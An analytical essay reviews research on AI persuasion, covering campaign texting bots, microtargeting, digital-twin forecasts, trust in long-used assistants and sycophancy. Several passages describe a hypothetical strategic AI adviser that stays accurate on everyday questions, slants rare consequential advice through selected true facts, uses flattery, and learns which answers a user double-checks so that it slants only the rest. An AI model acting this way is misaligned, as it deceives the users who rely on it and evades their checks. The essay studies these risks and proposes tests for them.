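Some campaigns now use AI to answer voters who reply to their text messages. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political trains such systems for Democrats, said in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) that between 5 and 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. On those figures, between one in 200 and one in 50 recipients has a conversation as long as the ones in the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that the firm had sent more than 3 million texts and held more than 35,000 conversations, or about 12 for every 1,000 texts.

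These numbers tightly limit the overall effect. Even if each text went to a different person and every conversation moved opinion by 13.9 points, the average change among everyone texted would be about 0.16 points, before any of it faded. An AI that persuaded twice as well, or got twice as many people to reply, would raise that to 0.32.

The figures come from a company that sells the service, and there is no control group. They are evidence that some voters will talk to a campaign's AI, but not that it changes their minds. The same limit applies to a chatbot that texted undecided voters before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the candidate the chatbot supported won, but she might well have won without it. Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage".

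These systems also select what voters hear. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos builds them, told CBS that a campaign loads in its own speeches, press releases and website, and that the AI discusses only that material. This probably makes the AI invent less, and it guarantees that voters hear the facts the campaign chose. Vector trains its AI in deep canvassing, which did worse in the British experiments than simply telling a model to be persuasive.

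Political scientists who have reviewed the wider evidence expect limited effects. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues predict that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), a review of the 2024 elections, gives the difficulty of reaching the intended audience as one reason AI mattered less than many had feared.

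These forecasts mostly concern persuaders who seek out an audience, but some voters now start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with the chatbot, many times longer than any conversation in the experiments. The chatbot told him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views and offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Rafael Batista, who ran the number-puzzle experiment with Griffiths, warned that such a system might still select facts that reinforce a voter's existing leaning.

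## Whether predicting the individual adds much

The AI persuaders that beat expert humans seem to have done so mainly by saying more, whereas the fear about a superhuman predictor is about its knowledge of the individual. But a persuader can also find a message that works on nearly everyone by testing messages on a crowd, without modelling any single person. An adviser who knows that salary impresses most people can open with salary every time, and predicting the individual helps only when something else would move that listener more.

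A fair test compares a tailored message with the best general one. Comparing it with a message picked at random, or one tailored to somebody else, makes tailoring look more effective than it is.

### What a profile of the listener adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest test, which gave some persuaders information about the listener in three ways. The first method added the listener's opening score and written reasons to the model's instructions. The second trained models on conversations that included those details and nine more, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third gave the same information to the system that forecast the effect of each draft reply. On average, personal information added 0.43 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any study. The average conversation moved people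 by 9.4 points, so personal information contributed less than a twentieth of that.

The design may have kept this gain small. A model without the profile still talked with the listener for several minutes and could learn a lot from the replies. A persuader that makes many claims also has less need to know in advance which one will matter. A profile should help more when the persuader can say very little.

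*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind, because GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each of a debate's three stages. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of a participant ending closer to the opponent's side were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

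That comparison changes both the persuader and the information available to it. Salvi and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but this result rested on a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (2026) puts the difference in odds at 48.7 per cent, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6, so it could be due to chance. Only about 150 participants faced GPT-4 in each version of the debate, too few to tell a large benefit from none. Human debaters did not detectably benefit from the same information.

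Tailoring helped more clearly with video advertisements. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, tested advertisements about an immigration bill and universal basic income on more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train a model to pick an advertisement for each kind of viewer. In a second round with over 5,000 people, they compared its picks with the best single advertisement and with random ones. According to MIT News' *Study*, tailoring to one trait, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement.

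If the best single advertisement moves people by 2 points, a 70 per cent gain raises that to 3.4. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News, "It's clearly not mind control." The benefit of targeting differed a lot between the two policies, and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Targeting people by up to four traits worked no better than targeting them by one. So the benefit seems to come from broad differences between groups, which a campaign can learn without knowing much about any individual.

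Some tests of written messages found no gain from tailoring them to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 tailor messages to people's real political and demographic traits, and these messages did no better than the best untailored one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailoring had no demonstrable advantage over a single generic message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found mixed results for charity appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong traits consistently did worst, behind even the generic ones.

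A British experiment tested messages tailored to each person's predicted preferences rather than to one or two traits. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of climate messages made up of different pledges and framings. A model trained on these choices then assembled a message for each member of a new sample. One broad message, built from the most popular components, raised support for net zero policies from 42 to 52 per cent. The individual messages did better than the broad one only among people who already favoured climate action.

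The predictions did contain some information, because messages that people were likely to dislike reduced their support. They reduced it by more than the well-matched messages raised it. But the model had learned which messages people preferred, and people can like a message without changing their opinion.

Some of the more favourable studies also measure something close to liking. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated advertisements that matched their personality as slightly more persuasive. A simulation based on the ratings suggested that better matching would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that pop-up warnings did not remove the benefit of matching. Even a small effect that survives a warning could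 matter in a close election.

Records of conversations also suggest that tailoring has a minor influence. In Chen and colleagues' ratings of conversations, tailored messages were associated with slightly larger shifts in opinion. This association was about a fifth as strong as the one for calls to action, and neither shows what caused the shifts. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most AI persuasion experiments use generic messages, so there is less evidence about tailoring than the number of experiments might suggest.

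### Reading the listener's body

Unlike a profile, a listener's reactions change from one sentence to the next. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave GPT-4 Turbo access to some of those reactions. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets that recorded heart rate and pupil size, and each had four spoken conversations in which the chatbot argued against their opinions. The chatbot received the signals in two of these conversations. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

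With the signals, listeners moved on average 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a scale from 1 to 7 than without them, or about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is many times what a profile added in *Levers*. Listeners moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 53 per cent of conversations with the signals and 26 per cent of those without. But with so few people, the plausible range for the average difference is wide, from about 1 to 18 points on the scale from 0 to 100.

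It is also unclear whether the signals gave the chatbot any useful information. Whenever it received them, it was also instructed to infer the listener's state and choose a suitable tone. It then asked fewer questions, with a question mark in 68 per cent of its replies rather than 92 per cent. Perhaps plain assertions are more persuasive, whatever the listener's pulse. A better comparison would keep the instructions but give the chatbot another person's signals. If that worked just as well, the gain would not have come from reading the individual listener.

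### How well models forecast one person

Small gains from personal data have two possible explanations. People may respond to messages in much the same way, so there is little individual variation to predict. Or they may respond very differently, and current models can't tell who will respond to what. If the second explanation is right, a better predictor could help much more.

The best evidence on what models can infer about individuals comes from simulated respondents, sometimes called digital twins. These are language models that are given a person's earlier answers and used to predict how that person would answer new questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a set of twins that were 72 per cent accurate, which is 88 per cent as accurate as people were when reproducing their own earlier answers.

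Such figures can be misleading, because if most people answer a question at around 70 out of 100, guessing 70 for everyone will usually be close. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, therefore compared twins with simpler guesses across 19 new studies and 1,784 people. In the table, accuracy is 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the answer scale. The correlation measures how well the forecasts distinguished between people on the same question.

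| Information behind the forecast | Accuracy (%) | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 of the person's earlier answers | 74.8 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 62.9 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person was almost as accurate as one given hundreds of their answers. The answers did help to distinguish people, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.197. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes the related point that matching a population's results doesn't show that a simulation has preserved individual answers.

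Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, separated predicting the average answer to a question from predicting how individuals differ from that average. In Peng and colleagues' data, a model's average forecast for each question correlated at 0.774 with the average human answer. Across four datasets, however, forecasts explained only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of the variation in how individuals differed from the average, equivalent to correlations of about 0.13 to 0.33. In all four, using other people's average answer as the forecast for everyone was more accurate than using the model forecasts.

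Much of the remaining variation could have been random, and so impossible for any model to predict. To check, Ahn and colleagues used questions that the same people had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. About 61 per cent of the variation was stable. Most of this stable part was specific to how a person answered particular questions. For example, someone might like jazz more than most people do but dislike coriander. The model captured about a tenth of that part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58 per cent.

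In Peng and colleagues' data, the more capable GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the individual variation than GPT-4.1, and training on human answers made the models worse at predicting the question-specific part. But a standard statistical method, trained on other people's answers to the same questions, explained two to three times as much as the language model did. The records therefore contained useful information that the language model had missed or lacked the examples to use. Models did better on people's support for policies, which political persuaders would care most about. They captured about a quarter of the stable, question-specific part there, compared with under 1 per cent on most other questions.

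Predicting what a person will answer is still easier than predicting how much a message will change that answer. The job adviser needs to know how far each possible message would move this listener, and a model's ability to produce realistic answers doesn't establish that it can predict this. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection.

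### A formula for the gain from choosing

Even a weak forecast can be useful to a persuader with many messages to choose from. The earlier illustration of testing messages on a model of the listener rests on a simple formula. Suppose the effects of the available messages on one person have a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, and forecasts have a correlation *r* with the true effects. If the persuader sends whichever of *n* messages has the highest forecast, then

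expected shift ≈ *m* + *r* × *s* × *E*(*n*)

*E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest forecast is about *E*(*n*) standard deviations above the average forecast. That message's true effect is, on average, only *r* times as many standard deviations above the average effect, because some of its apparent advantage is forecasting error.

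The table takes *m* as 5 percentage points and *s* as 3.

| Messages (*n*) | *E*(*n*) | Shift if *r* = 1 (pp) | Shift if *r* = 0.3 (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 14.7 | 7.9 |

When *r* is 0.3, a persuader who searches a thousand messages does worse than a perfect forecaster who searches ten. The persuader would have to search about four million to do as well. Accuracy matters much more than the number of messages searched, because *E*(*n*) grows so slowly.

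Like the earlier illustration, the formula assumes bell curves and messages that don't just repeat one another. It also assumes that forecasts stay equally accurate for unusual messages, but a long search may turn up messages whose effects the forecaster overestimates. Finally, it assumes that the listener doesn't become suspicious about why the persuader chose that message.

*Levers* allows a rough check on real conversations. Its forecaster chose the best of 12 drafts at each turn in one study and the best of 20 in another. With 12 drafts, the Llama models gained 2.32 points. If the whole conversation is treated as a single choice, that gain implies that *r* × *s* was about 1.4, so 1,000 drafts would add about 4.6 points. Commercial models showed no detectable gain with 12 drafts and gained 0.80 points with 20. The 20-draft result implies that *r* × *s* was about 0.4, so 1,000 drafts would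 add only about 1.4 points.

Better forecasts and more varied drafts could raise these figures. But *r* may never reach 1, because people's responses are partly random. If reactions to messages were as unstable as the repeated answers that Ahn and colleagues studied, the highest possible *r* would be about 0.78. In the table's example, 1,000 messages would then produce a shift of 12.6 points rather than 14.7.

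### Steering choices through rewards

Models of human choice have steered people more successfully in simple games. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, trained a neural network to imitate people's choices, then trained a second system against it to set which choices were rewarded. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two options. The system had to give each option the same number of rewards overall, but could control when they were available. People picked the option it favoured about 70 per cent of the time.

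This resembles truthful selection because every reward was real and the system influenced people only by choosing which ones they would see. It also shows that an AI can practise on a model of people and then use what it learns on real people.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to compare mathematical models of choice with the psychological rules of thumb people usually rely on to influence others. Entrants designed schedules of rewards to steer players towards one of two options. The organisers later reported that a schedule designed with a mathematical model had worked best. This result is about how people choose in general, since a schedule fixed in advance can't respond to the person playing.

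Steering people's choices with rewards in a game is weak evidence about steering their beliefs. As with the number puzzles, players have little relevant knowledge and almost nothing at stake. They also learn about the options only from the rewards, so whoever sets the rewards controls nearly all the evidence players have.

Feedback differs just as much. In a game, the system sees what the player did after every reward, perhaps a hundred times in a few minutes, whereas a persuader has to infer a listener's beliefs from what the listener says. Rand made a similar point to MIT News, saying that a company learns whether its advertisement led to a purchase, but campaigns find it much harder to learn how anybody voted.

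### How different people would have to be

To see how much a perfect predictor could add, we can divide the spread in messages' effects into two parts. Let *g* be the standard deviation of the messages' average effects across all listeners, and *d* the standard deviation of the part specific to this listener. If the two parts are independent, *s*² = *g*² + *d*².

A persuader can exploit the first part without predicting how any individual will respond, by testing messages on a crowd, as American campaigns already do. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 such experiments, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people.

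If *s* is 3 and the two parts are equal, each has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. With 1,000 messages, the best general message then moves the listener by 11.9 points, and the best message for this listener by 14.7. Perfect knowledge of the individual therefore adds 2.8 points, while forecasts with a correlation of 0.3 with the individual part would add only 0.3. That is close to the 0.43 points in *Levers*, but the match doesn't confirm the result because the inputs here are invented.

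For perfect prediction to add 15 points to the best general message, *d* would have to be about 6.4, three times *g*. A typical message that moved people by 5 points on average would then push about a fifth of listeners away from the conclusion and move another fifth more than 10 points towards it. People with the same politics, age and schooling would have to differ this much in their responses, because a persuader can adjust for differences between groups without a model of the individual.

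The advertising experiments give little sign of such large differences. Effects in the 2016 presidential race varied little with the viewer's party, and considering extra traits added nothing in Tappin and colleagues' study. But comparing groups can't detect differences that are unique to each person, and Ahn and colleagues found that most stable differences in survey answers are of this kind. If people's reactions to arguments resemble their answers to survey questions, the part of a reaction that is specific to the listener could be much larger than these experiments suggest.

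Existing data could provide a first check on whether persuasive effects vary from person to person. Suppose that changes in opinion between the two ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points in a control group. If a message's effects also varied with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, independently of those changes, the standard deviation among people who heard it would be about 11.9. A large experiment could easily detect the difference. But this would not be enough to show that tailoring messages to individuals helps, because some people may be easier to persuade of anything. Knowing who they are helps a persuader decide whom to approach, but not what to say to them.

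A stronger test would give the same people many messages on different subjects, then try each kind of argument on them again with new material. If people who responded unusually well to one kind of argument did so again, their past responses could help predict what would persuade them. Even then, the prediction would add much only if a long general case left out the point that persuades them.

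## Whether long reliance on one adviser raises the limit

A persuader who can't predict a listener well may still have the listener's trust. In most experiments so far, people had one conversation with a stranger, but someone who uses an AI assistant may consult it every day for years. Mercier told Wiblin that if a friend who knew computers said one computer was better than another, he might take the friend's word for it and change his mind. People may come to trust an assistant in the same way after it has helped them with their spreadsheets for years.

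Such an assistant could be accurate and balanced almost all the time, and selective only on the few questions that matter to whoever controls it. Suppose the listener with the job offer has asked the same adviser about tax, recipes and a leaking boiler, and has always received good advice. The adviser now mentions nine good points about the job and three bad ones.

A good record should reassure the listener less than it might seem to, because it is strong evidence of an adviser's competence but weak evidence of its goodwill. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be careless, honest or strategic. A careless adviser gets 70 per cent of everyday questions right, and an honest one 99 per cent. A strategic adviser is just as accurate on these as an honest one, but slants its advice on the rare questions where it has something to gain. If the listener checks ten everyday answers and finds them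 all correct, the chance that the adviser is careless falls from 33 per cent to under 2. The chance that it is strategic rises from 33 to 49 per cent, because a strategic adviser also answers everyday questions well. The record is better evidence of goodwill if it includes questions on which the adviser had a reason to mislead.

### What people learn from an adviser's record

Jones and colleagues had each student discuss five questions with an AI, and also varied the AI's record. In some groups the AI argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and in others it argued for the wrong answer in all four. The table shows how often the AI then changed the student's mind in the fifth conversation, for each of the first three experiments.

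| Student's view before the last conversation | Told the right answers along the way? | Persuaded by an AI that had always been right (%) | Persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| Unsure | No | 90 | 89 |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Confident and correct | No | 38 | 48 |

Students learned to discount the unreliable AI only if they were told the right answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48 per cent of the confident students. That was 10 percentage points more than the AI with a perfect record, though the difference could be due to chance. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically.

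Even with feedback, unsure students who had seen an AI fail four times still followed it in 61 per cent of cases. Some of that is guesswork, since students this unsure would be expected to switch by chance about 40 per cent of the time, compared with only about 3 per cent for confident students.

The 67 per cent figure comes closest to the case of a reliable adviser that misleads once. These students were on average 95 per cent sure of a correct answer, and an AI that they knew had been right four times persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon it. Among students who had the same conversations but never learned that the AI was right, the figure was 38 per cent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the feedback also showed students that two of their own confident answers had been wrong, which may have made them more willing to change their answers.

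Checking an adviser's everyday answers may therefore give more influence to a competent adviser that misleads people only occasionally, even though it protects them against an incompetent one.

The AI's record also mattered when it gave no reasons. Some students saw only a message stating which answer was correct. Among confident students who received feedback, the message changed the minds of 25 per cent if earlier messages had been right and 6 per cent if they had been wrong. People can start relying on a source that keeps turning out to be right without the rapport that long conversations may build.

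### AI advisers and human ones

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and paired each with either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone who received advice also learned the right answers. They ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human in 65 per cent, including conversations in which they had agreed from the start. In first conversations that began in disagreement, the AI persuaded 83 per cent of the people it advised and the humans persuaded 50 per cent.

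People therefore trusted the AI before it had any record, which left little room for trust to grow. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right before, and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. The comparison most favourable to a rise suggests that a perfect record increased the AI's success from 74 to 90 per cent, but the evidence was weaker when the researchers calculated the starting point differently. For human advisers, the record made no detectable difference (51 against 45 per cent).

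These human advisers were strangers with no special expertise who had just answered the same questions themselves, and about half the time they had to argue against their own first answer. Such an adviser can be right without being able to explain why, so people may give them little credit for being right. The result shows that people defer more to an AI than to an ordinary stranger, but they might defer much more to a doctor or an old friend.

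All five conversations took place in one session, and in the first experiment they averaged just over a minute each. Nobody earned more for correct answers. Years of use might increase people's trust through habit or affection, or reduce it by giving them more chances to notice mistakes.

#### True but misleading statements

An AI rater also checked 3,563 conversations from the four experiments for 14 features, including misleading statements, defined as technically true statements that pointed towards the wrong answer. The odds of success were 51 per cent higher when the AI advisers used them, which would raise a success rate of 70 per cent to 78 per cent.

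However, the AI advisers were free to lie and usually did when defending a wrong answer. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without false ones, so the result can't show how well selecting true statements works on its own. Even the human raters who checked the method often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

Flattery also correlated with successful persuasion, and it was the only feature of the adviser's opening message that predicted it. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the persuasion. But a truthful persuader could easily use it, since most people have done something that deserves praise.

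### Repeated contact without extra trust

Regular contact could raise the ceiling even if trust never grew, because each conversation can top up what remains of the last. Suppose every conversation moves a listener by 10 percentage points, and 40 per cent of the shift is left a month later, as it was with GPT-4o in the British experiments. After the second monthly conversation the listener is 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14 points from the starting view, and after the third 15.6. If each conversation adds *d* points and a share *r* survives until the next one, the total shift approaches

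*d* / (1 − *r*)

With monthly conversations, the limit is 10/0.6, or about 17 points. With weekly ones, about 80 per cent of the effect survives from one conversation to the next, so the limit is 10/0.2, or 50 points.

The weekly figure is almost certainly too high. It assumes that the twentieth conversation is as persuasive as the first, although the adviser would probably have used its best facts early. It also assumes that the effect of many conversations fades as it did after one. If the effect fades because people talk to others or remember their old reasons, weekly conversations would still compete with those influences. But the calculation shows why a small effect that mostly wears off could matter more when the persuader is always available.

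### Fluency and helpfulness as empty cues

People may trust AI from the start because it resembles a person who deserves trust. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that fluency, helpfulness and apparent disinterest are "honest non-signals". The AI really has these qualities, but they aren't evidence of the knowledge or care they would indicate in a person. Someone who can explain tax law clearly has usually studied it, and someone who spends an hour on your problem probably cares about you. A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, and staying patient takes it almost no effort.

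Suppose that 80 per cent of people who understand tax law can explain it fluently, and 20 per cent of those who don't can fake it. A listener who is 50 per cent confident that a person understands the subject should become 80 per cent confident after hearing a fluent explanation, because the odds quadruple. If an AI is equally fluent whether or not its answer is sound, the same explanation should leave the listener's confidence at 50 per cent. A listener who judges the AI as they would a person will therefore be 30 points too confident.

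Maynard argues that people who ignore an advertisement calling a product the best in the world may not be as wary of an AI's answer. The advertisement obviously took little effort and comes from someone who obviously wants a sale, whereas the AI's answer looks as though it took effort, responds to the user's exact question and usually has no visible motive behind it. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) similarly suggests that AI text may not trigger checks that evolved for judging human speakers.

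This would make it easier to steer people by choosing which true statements to tell them, because listeners who think an adviser has no interest in their decision have little reason to ask why it mentioned nine good points and three bad ones. Maynard's argument is about AI designed to be helpful, and he leaves deliberate manipulation aside, but a manipulative AI could have the same manner.

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, accepts that fluent, confident prose makes AI seem trustworthy, but he doesn't think it stops readers from being vigilant. He argues that readers automatically compare each claim with what they know, then either act on a mismatch or let the confident prose override it. Consistent with this, students in Jones and colleagues' experiment without feedback rated the AI that was always wrong as mistaken more often than the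 one that was always right, yet they followed both equally.

Kubsch's standard also shows that vigilance can do little about omissions. He counts readers as properly vigilant if they trust a claim they know of no reason to doubt, even if it turns out to be false. By that standard, the listener who accepts nine true points about the job has made no mistake.

#### Evidence for the hypothesis, and what would test it

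Maynard presents his argument as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. He cites experiments in which easily processed statements seemed truer even to people who knew enough to reject them, and warnings didn't remove the effect. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers who had no information about sources rated fluent AI fabrications 6.28 on average and true text 5.78, a difference that could be due to chance. That suggests they couldn't tell the two apart, but it doesn't show that fluency was the reason.

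Other findings fit less well. The AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, although it presumably remained fluent and polite. If fluency and politeness gave AI a large advantage by themselves, it should have kept some of its lead. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be easier to influence, because they use AI more and are overconfident about spotting its errors. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, which counts against this. Students who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no more resistant than others, though few claimed advanced knowledge.

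Maynard proposes comparing AI text with equally fluent human text, and adding hesitation or clear statements of uncertainty to the AI text to see whether readers trust it less. A good version of this test would keep the facts and arguments identical, because a halting explanation often contains less information. Kubsch wants to measure whether people check claims when nothing prompts them to. He points out that a questionnaire can't measure this, because people can't report a check they never made.

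Neither proposal directly tests the effect of long reliance. Researchers could give people an assistant for six months and have it answer ordinary questions accurately. On a few balanced questions chosen in advance, it would present mostly the facts on one side, with the side picked at random. A second group would get the same answers to those questions from an assistant they had never used. If the familiar assistant moved people much further, that would show long reliance raises the limit on how far selected true facts can steer people. Telling only some users how accurate the assistant's everyday answers had been would separate the effect of a proven record from the effect of habit.

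### Delusions during long conversations

Amodei cites users who develop delusions while talking to chatbots as evidence that AI could come to control people's beliefs. Their conversations can go on for far longer than any experiment. These cases suggest that a few people may be affected much more strongly than the averages from paid surveys imply.

Individual cases can't show how often this happens or how much the chatbot contributes. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. If one in 5,000 of them would have a first psychotic episode in a given year even without the chatbot, that is 140,000 people, many of whom would be using it as they became ill. A transcript can show that the chatbot encouraged a false idea, but to find out whether it made the illness more likely or more severe, researchers would have to follow similar people who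 used chatbots to different degrees, starting before anyone was ill. Otherwise they could mistake a symptom for a cause, since someone who is becoming ill and sleeping badly may spend more of the night talking to a chatbot.

A chatbot could plausibly make things worse through sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Maynard describes research in which human raters sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Developers train models on such preferences, so the models can learn to agree. Batista and Griffiths used number puzzles to show that confirmation can make people surer of a wrong idea even when every example is true. A vulnerable person who already suspects that strangers are sending coded messages could get that kind of confirmation from a chatbot for hours at a time.

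In such a conversation, the user supplies the conclusion and the chatbot goes along with it. The AI advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments also yielded more often over time, abandoning the answer they were supposed to defend in 0.8 per cent of first conversations and 9 per cent of fifth ones. This was partly because many of the fifth conversations required them to argue against a confident student who was right.

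Nobody picked these delusions in advance, so the reports aren't evidence of steering. They also don't show what true statements can achieve, since a chatbot that tells someone their delusion is real is saying something false. A truthful persuader might exploit the same weakness by pointing out real coincidences to a frightened person. That is a good reason to protect vulnerable users, but we can't infer from it how far most people could be led.

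### Friends, rival advisers and the cost of being caught

People with a trusted adviser usually have others. The person with the job offer can ask a partner, read former employees' reviews or put the same question to another AI. Mercier told Wiblin that he wasn't worried about AI misinformation, but admitted that he knew little about language models. Much of his answer was that people already have more to read than they will ever get through, so another thousand articles would change little. This is a good argument about propaganda, but it doesn't apply to an assistant whose advice the user has asked for.

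He also expects people to stop listening to a source that exaggerates, because they will get feedback. Even an adviser that rarely misleads people risks being caught. Suppose it slants ten answers, and the user gets a second opinion on one answer in five and spots the slant in half of the slanted answers they check. The chance of catching any one slanted answer is 10 per cent, but the chance of catching at least one of the ten is 65 per cent. Occasional checks are a useful defence if the adviser can't predict them. An adviser that predicts well might learn that this user double-checks medical advice but never financial advice, and slant only the financial advice.

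An adviser caught giving a slanted answer may lose little trust. After students in the first experiment saw an AI get everything wrong, they thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. The researchers had in fact told it to mislead them. An omission is even easier to excuse, because any short answer leaves things out. The sellers in Rogers and colleagues' negotiation turned against buyers who had paltered, but only after the researchers revealed the buyers' plans.

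Friends may be less persuasive than AI, but they also seem less able to make a false case convincing. In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for GPT-5. The gap between truth and falsehood looks bigger for humans, though the experiment was too small to establish this.

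*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) argues that people who distrust human advisers can come to rely on AI instead, partly because it seems neutral. Users may also ask their usual assistant whether to believe a rival source. Maynard worries about this kind of delegation, in which people rely on AI to evaluate information as well as find it. An assistant used to persuade them could accurately list a rival's past mistakes and leave out its own.

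#### Hearing both sides

In experiments on structured debate, people hear an advocate for each side, so each advocate can expose what the other leaves out. Jones and colleagues cite two of these experiments, one with human debaters (Michael and others, 2023) and one with AI debaters (Khan and others, 2024), as reasons to expect the truth to have an advantage in debate. Khan and others also tested people who heard from only one AI, arguing for an assigned answer. In that setup, more skilful persuaders reduced the truth's advantage.

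This is a reason to ask two opposed advisers rather than rely on one good one. But the debates gave people both sides of a question that had a right answer, whereas someone choosing a job has to think to ask for the other side and may never learn which choice was better. Two assistants that learned from the same documents may also have the same gaps. If neither has a record of why the last two people left the job, the listener learns little more from their agreement than from one of them alone.

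Outsiders can find a pattern no single user could see. One conversation that gives nine good points about a job and three bad ones looks like an ordinary summary. But if researchers asked an assistant about hundreds of jobs and it favoured the same employer whenever the evidence was balanced, chance would be an unlikely explanation. An assistant with millions of users is easier to test this way than a human adviser who talks to each client in private, provided it gives researchers the same answers as everyone else.
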